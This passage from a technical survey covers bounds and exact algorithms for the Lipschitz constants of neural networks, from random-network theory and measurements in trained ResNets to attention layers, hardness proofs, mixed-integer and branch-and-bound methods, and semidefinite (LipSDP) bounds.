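The true constant stays small because a random layer leaves most lengths roughly unchanged. Multiplying a vector by one of the square matrices doubles its expected squared length, but at a fixed input the gates close about half of the neurons, which cancels the doubling. Dirksen and colleagues show that, with high probability, a given vector's length after all the hidden layers is between half and $e$ times its original length. Each matrix does stretch some directions by nearly $2.83$. But the inputs have only $d$ dimensions, and when $N$ is much larger than $d$, the leading direction of a random matrix is almost perpendicular to any small subspace chosen independently of the matrix. In wide enough networks, the hidden layers together have a Lipschitz constant below a fixed number, whereas the product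 bound grows by a factor of about $2.83$ with each layer.

The factor $\sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)}$ comes from the last layer, whose weights form a vector $w$. For a given input and direction of movement, the hidden layers produce a vector $v$ of length about 1, and the slope of the output is the inner product of $w$ and $v$. Over the random choice of $w$, this slope is a normal variable with a standard deviation of about 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such slope over all inputs and directions. The largest of $M$ independent standard normal variables is about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, and the proof shows that the logarithm of the number of appreciably different vectors $v$ is of order $d\,\ln(eH)$. The product bound instead uses the full length of $w$, which is $\sqrt N$, as if some input made $v$ point along $w$.

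An earlier paper by some of the same mathematicians, *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023), showed that with one hidden layer the constant is of order $\sqrt d$ whatever the biases. For deeper networks it proved a lower bound of $\sqrt d/4$, but its upper bound on the average constant contained the factor $(2\sqrt2)^H$. The product bound grows with depth at exactly this rate, so it remained possible that the constant did too. The newer theorem rules this out for wide networks without biases.

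Biases change the gap only moderately. Setting all the biases of a ReLU network to zero cannot increase its Lipschitz constant, because far from the origin the biases become negligible and the network behaves like its bias-free version. The lower bound therefore holds with any biases. For biases drawn from a fixed normal distribution with mean zero, Dirksen and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt H+\sqrt{\ln N})$. This is about 58 in the example above, again taking the unknown factor as 1. Other common choices for the size of the starting weights multiply whole layers by a constant, so they scale the product and the true Lipschitz constant equally and don't change the slack factor.

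The paper also shows that at any nonzero input chosen before the weights are drawn, the gradient has a length of order $\sqrt d$. The maximum over all inputs is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$, which is 1.8 for ten hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred. So in a wide random network without biases, the gradient at one input estimates the Lipschitz constant nearly as well as a search over all inputs. But the argument requires the weights to be independent of each other and of the input, and training removes both kinds of independence.

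### Small trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap in trained networks in 2018. They first tested fully connected ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer, fitted to 15,000 points of a randomly generated smooth function of two variables. With only two inputs, they could evaluate the Jacobian on a fine grid and come close to the true constant. They then tested convolutional networks trained on MNIST, which have too many inputs for a grid. For these, they searched for steep points by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape local maxima. The table lists the product bound, their tighter SeqLip estimate and the value found by the grid or the annealing.

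| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Largest Jacobian norm found | Product divided by that norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5.0 |
| Two inputs, 5 layers | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 19 |
| Two inputs, 7 layers | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 6.8 |
| MNIST, 5 layers | 790 | 335 | 22.2 | 36 |
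| MNIST, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 | 278 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 | 42,000 |

For the two-input networks, the last column is close to the slack factor. Between four and ten layers, the product rose almost 600-fold, while the steepest slope on the grid rose 2.6-fold. SeqLip reduced the ten-layer bound by a factor of 7.8, far less than the factor of 30,000 expected from the idealized $1/\pi$ calculation, and the reduced bound was still 144 times too large.

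The MNIST figures are less certain because annealing can miss the steepest points. In the ten-layer network with two inputs, it reached only 5.77, while the grid found 17.1. If it fell short by the same factor on the ten-layer MNIST network, the slack there would be about 14,000 instead of 42,000. The product is 5.4 times the SeqLip estimate, so the slack is at least about 5.4. This minimum is approximate because the search inside SeqLip is not exact either.

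For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 36 million and a SeqLip value of 5.45 million. Their product is about 46 times the one Szegedy and colleagues had published. Scaman and Virmaux attribute the difference to using different weights. They had no useful lower estimate and called it an open question whether these values were close to the true constant or far above it.

### Training and large networks

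In 2023, Khromov and Singh tracked the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm at the training inputs throughout training. Both can be computed for networks much too large for tighter algorithms, which let the researchers study fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on datasets up to the size of ImageNet, and repeat most experiments with four random initializations.

Training a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons on a small synthetic version of MNIST raised the sampled value by a factor of 63 and the product by a factor of 66. Part of this growth doesn't make the bound looser, because training with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps pushing the scores further apart, and multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the product and the true Lipschitz constant equally. In a network with 65,536 hidden neurons, the sampled value rose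 40-fold and the product only 10-fold, so the ratio of the product to the sampled value shrank during training. This may be because, according to the formula for random networks, very wide layers start with a large excess from their width alone.

Depth has a more consistent effect, widening the gap both before and after training. When Khromov and Singh added hidden layers of 64 neurons to a small network, the product after training grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3, and the sampled value roughly as depth squared. Before training, the product rose slightly with depth while the sampled value fell steeply.

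Their largest test used ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier. They trained three copies on ImageNet for 90 epochs (complete passes through the data) and evaluated the Jacobian at 200,000 of the training images. The product bound was already about $10^{27}$ before training, and by the end it was roughly 40 orders of magnitude above the sampled value. According to their fitted trend lines, the product grew about 20-fold between epochs 60 and 90, while the sampled value grew by a factor of 1.2.

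ResNet50's gap of forty orders of magnitude is a factor of 6.3 per layer when spread evenly over 50 layers, compared with 2.0 for the ten-layer network with two inputs and 2.9 for the ten-layer MNIST network. Some of the excess in ResNet50 also comes from how the bound counts layers. Khromov and Singh give batch normalization a separate factor, and merging it with the neighbouring convolution would lower the product by an amount they did not measure.

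A loose bound could still be useful for comparing networks if it rose and fell with the true constant, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. When Khromov and Singh widened convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, the product and the sampled value both rose until the network had about as many parameters as there were training images, and then fell. But when they penalized the sampled value while training a small fully connected network, the test loss fell and the product hardly changed.

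### How far to trust the sampled value

The ratio of product to sampled value is an upper limit on the slack factor. It equals the slack only if the samples include a point where the network is about as steep as it ever gets. Khromov and Singh argue that the sampled value is close to what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which is the largest Jacobian norm on the data distribution and in its neighbourhood. This is a local constant for a loosely defined region. They support the claim with several tests:

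- **Mixtures of examples.** For the small fully connected network, they added the 1,000 test examples and a million weighted averages of pairs of examples to the 4,000 training examples. The largest Jacobian norm remained much closer to the original sampled value than to the product.
- **Mixtures of the steepest examples.** For an 18-layer ResNet, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The distribution of norms moved upwards by less than a factor of 2.
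- **Adversarial inputs.** They perturbed CIFAR-10 images by a distance of up to 0.5, using 1,000 steps of a standard attack, in six convolutional networks. The largest norm increased in three of the networks, by at most 4.5%, and decreased in the other three.
- **Noisy inputs.** Adding random noise to the examples, so that they no longer resembled the training data, changed the sampled value only slightly.

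The toy classifier described earlier is the most complete check, because dense sampling covered the whole square that contained the data. This raised the largest norm by only 6%, and sampling a square with sides twice as long raised it no further. But that network had two hidden layers and 45 training points, and a million samples can cover a square far better than the 150,528-dimensional space of ImageNet images.

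None of the other tests searches directly for steep points. An average of two images is still close to the data in many respects. A standard adversarial attack looks for inputs with a high loss, which can occur where the network is fairly flat. Searching directly is difficult in a ReLU network because the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece. Its norm therefore has zero gradient there, so gradient ascent cannot increase it, as Scaman and Virmaux point out. Their crude annealing still found steeper points than the data contained. In the ten-layer MNIST network, the largest norm was 38.3 on the dataset and 107.8 after the search. In the ten-layer network with two inputs, the largest norm was 10.0 on the dataset and 17.1 on the grid.

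The choice of sample matters too, though less. For the 18-layer ResNet, Khromov and Singh compared random subsets of ImageNet with the whole training set. Subsets of 50,000 images gave an average maximum of 220.5, about 21% below the maximum for all 1.2 million images, and subsets of 200,000 fell short by about 11%. These percentages measure only how well a subset represents the training set, not how well the training set represents all possible inputs.

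So the known errors of sampling are factors of 2 or 3, which are negligible compared with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude. They would matter for a safety guarantee, which fails if the true constant is even slightly larger than the assumed one. No amount of sampling can rule out a narrow, very steep window like that in the earlier example of a nearly dead neuron, because sampling detects the window only if a sample lands in it.

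There is still good reason to think most of the gap in ResNet50 is slack. If the Jacobian norm were $10^{30}$ somewhere, moving one millionth in the steepest direction would change the scores by $10^{24}$, unless the steep region ended sooner. A true constant near the product would therefore require either enormous scores or steep regions far too thin to matter in ordinary computer arithmetic. This argument is not a proof, which would need a tighter upper bound, such as those that semidefinite programs provide for smaller networks.

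### Attention has no global constant

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have no product bound because of their self-attention layers. These layers replace each vector in a sequence with a weighted average of all the vectors, with weights that depend on their inner products. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unbounded.

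The idea is visible when each token is a single number. With tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a fixed nonzero weight $a$, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i=\sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}} .$$

If $x_i=0$, all the exponentials equal 1 and the output is the plain average of the tokens. Moving $x_i$ slightly away from zero shifts the weights towards the large tokens or towards the small ones, and the effect on the average depends on how far apart they are. The derivative is

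$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=\frac1n+a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n),$$

where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the tokens. Take three tokens $0$, $R$ and $-R$, with $a=1$. The derivative for the first token is $\tfrac13+\tfrac23R^2$, which is 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$. The weights of the layer stay the same throughout, so no number computed from them can limit its sensitivity. For this reason Khromov and Singh report only sampled values for the vision transformers that they tested.

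Kim and colleagues also designed an attention layer that uses distances between tokens instead of inner products and has a finite constant for all inputs of a given length. Inner-product attention also has a finite constant if the size of the tokens is bounded. Ordinary transformers meet this condition because a normalization layer rescales the tokens before attention. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that if every token has length at most $R$, the constant is at most of order $\sqrt n$ in the number of tokens $n$, and that this growth rate is the best possible for realistic sequence lengths. The paper also gives a bound that does not depend on $n$, but shows that this bound grows faster than exponentially in $R$ and cannot be improved much.

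Even with normalization, the product is still a loose bound for a whole transformer. The usual normalization layer subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so when the entries are almost equal, a tiny change in the token produces a large change in the result. To avoid dividing by zero, software adds a small number to the variance, commonly $10^{-5}$. This limits the magnification to $1/\sqrt{10^{-5}}$, or about 316, for a layer whose learned scaling factors are 1. A transformer with 12 blocks typically has two such layers per block, and these 24 layers alone would contribute a factor of $10^{60}$ to the product.

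More recent work has tended to analyze attention layers separately and locally. For example, *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) bounds the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention blocks. Such a bound can help stabilize training, but it does not determine the whole network's sensitivity.

Measurements on single attention layers also differ between ordinary data and the worst case. Castin and colleagues computed local Lipschitz constants in two pretrained language models, BERT and GPT-2. The constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$ with the number of tokens $n$ on real text, but as $\sqrt n$, the rate in their theorem, on inputs constructed to make it large. Going from 100 tokens to 10,000 would multiply the first by about 3 and the second by 10, so sampling only real text would underestimate how fast the worst case grows. However, the constructed inputs went directly into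 the attention layers, and it is not clear that any text would produce them.

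## Computing the constant exactly

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of their spectral norms. One could in principle compute every norm, but the number of pieces can grow quickly with input dimension and depth. One hidden layer of 100 neurons divides a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 pieces, but it can divide a ten-dimensional one into about 19 trillion. With $K$ layers of weights, $d$ inputs and at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer, the number of pieces can grow like $n^{(K-1)d}$.

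### Why one hidden layer is already hard

Scaman and Virmaux pose the problem as a yes-or-no question. Given two matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$ and a number $\ell$, is the Lipschitz constant of $f(x)=M_2\max(0,M_1x)$ at most $\ell$? They show that a fast answer would also solve a problem already known to be NP-hard, that of maximizing a convex quadratic function over a cube:

$$\max_{\sigma\in[0,1]^n}\ \sum_{i=1}^n (h_i^{\top}\sigma)^2,$$

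where $h_1,\dots,h_n$ are given linearly independent vectors with $n$ entries. A convex function on a cube is largest at a corner, but there are $2^n$ corners. To turn this into a network, take

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}h_1&h_2&\cdots&h_n\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&\cdots&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with the vectors as the columns of $M_1$. (Scaman and Virmaux add rows of zeros to $M_2$, which change nothing.) If the gates are $\sigma$, the Jacobian is

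$$M_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma)\,M_1=\begin{pmatrix}h_1^{\top}\sigma&\cdots&h_n^{\top}\sigma\end{pmatrix},$$

and its squared length is exactly the quadratic function. Because $M_1$ is invertible, some input produces any desired pattern of positive and negative neuron inputs, so every corner of the cube is a gate setting that the network can reach. The squared Lipschitz constant therefore equals the maximum.

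The same Jacobian is also the sum of the rows of $M_1$ whose gates are open, so the task is to find the subset of rows with the longest sum. For the rows $(3,0)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$, the best of the eight subsets is the first row alone, so the constant is 3. The product bound is $\sqrt{11}\cdot\sqrt3\approx5.7$. With 300 rows there would be about $2\times10^{90}$ subsets.

These hard networks compute convex functions, which are easy to minimize, but their Euclidean constant is still hard to find. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, also rule out, under a standard assumption, any algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the number of inputs. The problem can be easier for other distances. If we measure input changes by the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates, the constant is the largest entry, in absolute value, that a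 subset sum can have, and we can find it by summing the positive and negative entries of each column separately. If we measure them by the largest coordinate change, we only need to try all $2^d$ sign vectors as directions, which is feasible for a few inputs and any number of neurons.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that listing all the linear pieces is essentially the best possible way to compute the constant exactly for general ReLU networks. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that no algorithm solves the logic problem 3SAT in less than exponential time. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP, even for deep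 networks with one input and one output. A layer of two neurons can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so a one-input network with $k$ such layers can have $2^k$ pieces. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show that the related problem of deciding whether any input leads to a prescribed output is NP-complete even at a width of four neurons.

### Approximation is hard too

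*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) proves a much stronger limit for networks with two hidden layers. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $d^{1-c}$ of the true constant, for any $c>0$, when such a network has $d$ inputs and one output. The theorem applies to the two non-Euclidean distances above.

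The proof encodes a graph as a network. An independent set is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the size of the largest one is hard to approximate. The network has one input per vertex, and the first layer clips each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second layer also has one neuron per vertex, which switches on only when its own vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1. The vertices whose neurons are on at the same time therefore form an independent set. The output weights let each active neuron add exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the Lipschitz constant is the size of the largest independent set.

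Froese and colleagues also show that, for Euclidean distance, approximating the constant of a network with two hidden layers within any fixed factor is NP-hard. Suppose the network computes $\max(0,g(x))$, where $g$ is a network with one hidden layer and no biases. If $g$ is never positive, the last neuron is dead and the constant is 0. Otherwise the constant is positive. An estimate within any fixed factor would therefore reveal whether $g$ is ever positive, which is NP-hard to decide.

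All these theorems concern the worst case. The Lipschitz constant of a particular trained network may be easier to compute, and exact algorithms are practical only if it is.

### LipMIP: the network as an integer program

Jordan and Dimakis's algorithm, LipMIP, translates the question into a mixed-integer program, which maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities while requiring some variables to be whole numbers. It first computes limits $l\le z\le u$ on every neuron's input $z$, so it needs a bounded region and returns a local constant. Where $l<0<u$, a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1 represents the gate:

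$$l(1-a)\le z\le ua .$$

If $a=1$, this forces $z\ge0$, and if $a=0$, it forces $z\le0$. The neuron's output is $y=az$, a product of two variables, but four linear inequalities describe it exactly:

$$la\le y\le ua,\qquad z-u(1-a)\le y\le z-l(1-a).$$

The gradient calculation runs backwards through the network and multiplies by the same gates, so the program repeats these inequalities with gradient entries in place of $z$. It then maximizes the gradient's size. LipMIP uses the two non-Euclidean distances because that size must have a linear description.

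When $z=0$, the program may choose either value of $a$, and this can give a wrong answer. Jordan and Dimakis's example is

$$2x-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x),$$

which equals $x$ everywhere and has slope 1. The software library PyTorch sets the derivative of a ReLU at zero to 0, so automatic differentiation returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. Random samples almost never land exactly on such a point, but an optimizer looking for steep slopes would seek it out.

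The error arises because both neurons switch at the same point, although no neighbouring region has both gates closed. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such coincidences by assuming that the network is in general position. With $d$ inputs, the set where one neuron's input is zero must have dimension $d-1$, the set where two are zero must have dimension $d-2$, and so on, so no $d+1$ neurons switch at the same point. They prove that the chain rule then gives only Jacobians from the neighbouring pieces or weighted averages of them, which cannot raise the maximum. The set of networks that violate this condition has zero volume in the space of weights and biases, but it includes some natural cases, such as every network without biases that has more hidden neurons than inputs, because all of its first-layer neurons switch at the origin.

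On a desktop computer, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for networks with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, trained to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. The region allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The largest networks that Jordan and Dimakis tested had 8 inputs, three hidden layers of 40 neurons and 100 classes, and took 98 seconds on average. The standard deviations of the running times were about as large as the averages. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound, but in one test on synthetic data, a bound within 10% of the exact value took 51 seconds, while the exact value took 60 seconds. Letting the gates take fractional values reduced the time to 0.03 seconds, but the bound was nearly five times the exact value.

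Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, extend the approach to Euclidean distance by allowing quadratic constraints. They require

$$(\sigma-\tfrac12)\,z\ge\varepsilon$$

for each neuron with gate $\sigma$, so the gate must match the sign of the neuron's input. To measure the Jacobian, they send a vector of length at most 1 through the weight matrices and gates and maximize its squared length at the end. With $\varepsilon=0$ the result is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. With $\varepsilon>0$ the program has to stay away from switching points, and the result is a lower bound. For networks in general position, the lower bound reaches the true constant once $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and the upper bound equals it too.

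Sbihi and colleagues' example $x-1=\max(0,x-1)-\max(0,1-x)$ is not in general position, and the lower bound is 1 while the upper bound is 2. In another example, $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,x-1)$, the lower bound is correct at 1 for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5 but drops to 0 for larger $\varepsilon$, because the program can no longer reach the sloping part. They present only the formulation, without running times.

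### Branch and bound over the gates

Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021), in *LipBaB*, avoid a general-purpose integer solver and split the input region themselves. Their method works for any $p$-norm, including the Euclidean one:

1. Bound every neuron's input over the region, and mark its gate as open, closed or undecided.
2. Calculate the range of each Jacobian entry, letting undecided gates take any value from 0 to 1. The matrix of the largest absolute values has a norm at least as large as that of any Jacobian in the region.
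3. Pick an undecided neuron with no undecided gates in earlier layers. Its input is a linear function of $x$ (plus a constant), so a flat boundary divides the region into a part where the gate is open and a part where it is closed.
4. Bound each part in the same way and continue splitting.

The largest bound among the current parts is always a valid upper bound for the whole region. Once the part with the largest bound has no undecided gates, that bound is the norm of an actual Jacobian, so it equals the Lipschitz constant over the region.

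On Network C with zero biases, LipBaB starts with both gates undecided and a bound of 2. Splitting at $x=0$ leaves one gate open on each side and lowers the bound on both sides to 1, which is the true constant. LipBaB excludes the boundary from both parts, so it does not need general position. But the number of parts grows exponentially in the worst case, and Bhowmick and colleagues call exact computation for large networks almost infeasible. Splittgerber extended the method to other piecewise linear activations, including GroupSort, which sorts small groups of neurons by value. If the starting region is the whole input space, the result is the global constant.

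### Between exact and relaxed

Polynomial optimization provides a series of upper bounds that become tighter as one spends more computation. The slope of a network's output in a given direction is a polynomial in the gates and the coordinates of the direction. To show that a polynomial $p$ never exceeds $\lambda$, one can write $\lambda-p$ as a sum of terms that are visibly nonnegative. For two gates between 0 and 1, for example,

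$$1-(s_1+s_2-s_1s_2)=(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\ge0,$$

so $s_1+s_2-s_1s_2$ is at most 1. Bounding its three terms separately would give only 2. Allowing terms of higher degree can prove tighter bounds, but there are many more of them.

LiPopt, introduced by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher in *Lipschitz constant estimation of neural networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2019), finds such proofs by linear programming for networks with differentiable activations. It treats the gates as independent variables, so even a perfect solution can exceed the true constant. Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (2020), use semidefinite programming and also describe the ReLU itself by polynomial conditions, since $y=\max(0,z)$ exactly when $y\ge0$, $y\ge z$ and $y(y-z)=0$. Their calculation therefore takes into account the biases and which gates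 can be open together. It can use either Euclidean or largest-coordinate distance, because both unit balls have polynomial descriptions. The amount of computation rises steeply, because a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 variables has up to 4.6 million coefficients. Both methods reduce it by using the fact that each neuron interacts directly only with neighbouring layers.

Combettes and Pesquet, in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators* (2020), give a Euclidean bound whose cost is exponential in depth but not in width. It uses the identity $\max(0,t)=\tfrac12(t+|t|)$. Each gate matrix is therefore half the sum of the identity and a diagonal matrix of norm at most 1. For one hidden layer,

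$$L(f)\le\tfrac12\big(\|W_2W_1\|+\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|\big).$$

For network B, where $W_2W_1=0$, the bound is 1, which is exact. For a pair from network A, the bound is 55, while the true constant is 10 and the product of spectral norms is 100. Rotating the hidden axes by 45 degrees leaves the bound unchanged but raises the true constant to 50.5, which is close to the bound.

For $K$ layers, the bound is an average of $2^{K-1}$ products, one for each way of merging or separating the matrices at the $K-1$ activations. Ten layers give 512 terms, and fifty give about $6\times10^{14}$. One of the terms is the ordinary product bound, so the improvement cannot exceed a factor of $2^{K-1}$. For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, even the full 512-fold improvement would leave the bound at 2.2 times the steepest slope on the grid.

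### What exact values show about the slack

Researchers have computed exact constants only for small networks, where the product bound is only moderately loose. For Splittgerber's networks trained on $|x|$, the average product was 2.7 times the average true constant. Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants for the largest-coordinate distance, and the product must be multiplied by $\sqrt d$ to give a bound for that distance. The converted bound averaged 3.1 times the exact constant for networks trained on 1s and 7s, and 11 times for networks trained on synthetic data. The average Euclidean slack factors can be no larger than these ratios, because the sum of a gradient's absolute entries is at most $\sqrt d$ times its length, so the Euclidean constant is at least the exact value divided by $\sqrt d$. Both kinds of network had four layers of weights, and Scaman and Virmaux's four-layer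 networks gave similar ratios.

Exact values also make it possible to measure the error in estimates based on sampling. The largest gradient among 1,000 random points was on average 42% below the exact value for the networks trained on 1s and 7s and 33% below it for those trained on synthetic data. CLEVER, a statistical method that extrapolates from 512,000 sampled gradients, was 37% too low for the networks trained on 1s and 7s and 28% too high for the others.

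In another of Jordan and Dimakis's experiments, the absolute error of the estimates that take less computation grew during training. When they penalized the sum of squared weights, the exact constant ended up higher than without the penalty, although such a penalty pushes the layer norms down. That experiment used one small network with two inputs, so its results may not hold generally. None of these exact values comes from a network nearly as deep as ResNet50.

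## Tighter global bounds from semidefinite programming

Exact algorithms become impractical beyond a few dozen neurons per layer. For larger networks, the standard way to improve on the product bound is to solve a semidefinite program (SDP). An SDP minimizes a linear function of some unknowns under the constraint that a matrix, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, has no negative eigenvalues. SDPs are convex, so a solver can find the global minimum in polynomial time.

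*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the basis for most later methods. LipSDP replaces the exact shape of the activation functions with an inequality that every neuron satisfies. This gives an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant that is never larger than the product bound.

### One inequality per neuron

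Take any two inputs to the network, and let $\Delta$ stand for the difference between a quantity's values at those two inputs. A neuron's input changes by $\Delta z$ and its output by $\Delta y$. If the activation has slopes between 0 and 1, as ReLU and tanh do, then $\Delta y$ lies between 0 and $\Delta z$, which is the same as

$$\Delta y\,(\Delta z-\Delta y)\ge0 .$$

For slopes between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the inequality becomes $(\Delta y-\alpha\Delta z)(\beta\Delta z-\Delta y)\ge0$.

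LipSDP tightens the bound by using the fact that ReLU and tanh never decrease. The product bound uses only $|\Delta y|\le|\Delta z|$, which a decreasing activation could also satisfy. Kuang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function $\rho(\mu x)-\rho(\lambda x)$, where $\mu>\lambda>0$. If the slope of $\rho$ could be anything between −1 and 1, this function could be as steep as $\mu+\lambda$. If the slope of $\rho$ is between 0 and 1, the two terms partly cancel and the function is at most as steep as $\mu$.

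### From inequalities to a matrix

In a network with one hidden layer, $\Delta z=W_1\Delta x$, and the output changes by $W_2\Delta y$. The biases have already cancelled. Give each hidden neuron a multiplier $t_i\ge0$, and suppose that some number $\gamma$ satisfies

$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta y\|^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta y_i(\Delta z_i-\Delta y_i)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, including combinations that the network can never produce. For the combinations it does produce, every term on the right is nonnegative. The left side is then nonnegative too, so the output moves at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times as far as the input.

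Both sides are quadratic in the entries of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality. With the multipliers on the diagonal of a matrix $T$, it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\gamma I & W_1^{\top}T\\ TW_1 & -2T+W_2^{\top}W_2\end{pmatrix}\preceq0,$$

where $\preceq0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. The unknowns $\gamma$ and $T$ enter linearly, so minimizing $\gamma$ is an SDP.

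For $K$ layers of weights, each hidden layer contributes its own terms. Writing $\Delta y_0$ for $\Delta x$, the condition is

$$\gamma\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_K\Delta y_{K-1}\|^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Delta y_k^{\top}T_k\,(W_k\Delta y_{k-1}-\Delta y_k).$$

The corresponding matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so large networks are difficult. Suitable multipliers prove a bound, but the neurons' inequalities may imply a smaller one that no choice of multipliers proves.

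### Two networks solved by hand

Network B, which computes $|x|$, has input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,1)$. Let $\delta$ be the change in $x$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the changes in the two neurons' outputs. The neurons satisfy $p(\delta-p)\ge0$ and $q(-\delta-q)\ge0$, and the output changes by $p+q$. With both multipliers equal to 1, everything fits together in an identity:

$$\delta^2-(p+q)^2=2p(\delta-p)+2q(-\delta-q)+(\delta-p+q)^2 .$$

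No term on the right can be negative, so $|p+q|\le|\delta|$. LipSDP therefore gives 1, the true Lipschitz constant, where the product bound gives 2.

In network C the output weights are $(1,-1)$, and the output changes by $p-q$. The best multipliers are both 2:

$$4\delta^2-(p-q)^2=4p(\delta-p)+4q(-\delta-q)+(2\delta-p+q)^2+2(p+q)^2 .$$

This proves a bound of 2, the same as the product. No choice of multipliers gives a smaller bound, because $p=\delta$ and $q=-\delta$ satisfy both inequalities and change the output by $2\delta$. The bound is exact when both biases are 5, because such changes then occur. With zero biases, the two neurons are never active together, so the true constant is 1, but the inequalities do not encode this.

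For any network with one input, one hidden layer and one output, the minimization has a closed-form answer. If each neuron's input weight is multiplied by its output weight, LipSDP gives the sum of the positive products or the sum of the negative products, whichever is larger in absolute value. This is the steepest slope possible if the gates could be chosen freely. For the earlier network of 100 neurons with alternating output weights, LipSDP gives 50, half the product bound, whatever the biases are.

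### One multiplier per layer, per neuron or per pair

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of the program, which differ in the number of multipliers. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per hidden layer. LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Network adds one for each pair of neurons.

For a pair of layers from network A, with weight matrices $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$, LipSDP-Neuron gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 10, while LipSDP-Layer gives 50.5. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all neurons in a layer, so rotating the hidden axes does not change its bound. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives a network whose true constant is 50.5, so the bound cannot be lower than 50.5 for either network.

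LipSDP-Network turned out to be invalid. It assumes that any two neurons $i$ and $j$ with the same activation satisfy

$$(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j)\big[(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)-(\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j)\big]\ge0,$$

but Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, found a simple counterexample. Suppose that the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and that of another from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The differences are then $\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j=0.5$ and $\Delta y_i-\Delta y_j=-1$, so the left side is −1.5.

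The slope restriction applies to two points on the graph of the activation function, but this expression involves four. The original proof shifts the activation so that each neuron starts at the origin. Neurons with different starting points then have different shifted functions, but the proof treats them as the same.

Pauli and colleagues also give a network for which the error ruins the final bound:

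$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-\tfrac12 .$$

The network roughly follows a cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same change in input, so the false inequality would force their outputs to change equally. The difference between their outputs would then be constant, so LipSDP-Network accepts every positive number as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The other two versions do not use the false inequality and remain valid. Pauli and colleagues used the Neuron version to limit a network's Lipschitz constant during training, holding the multipliers fixed so that the constraint becomes linear in the weights.

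### What the bound cannot go below

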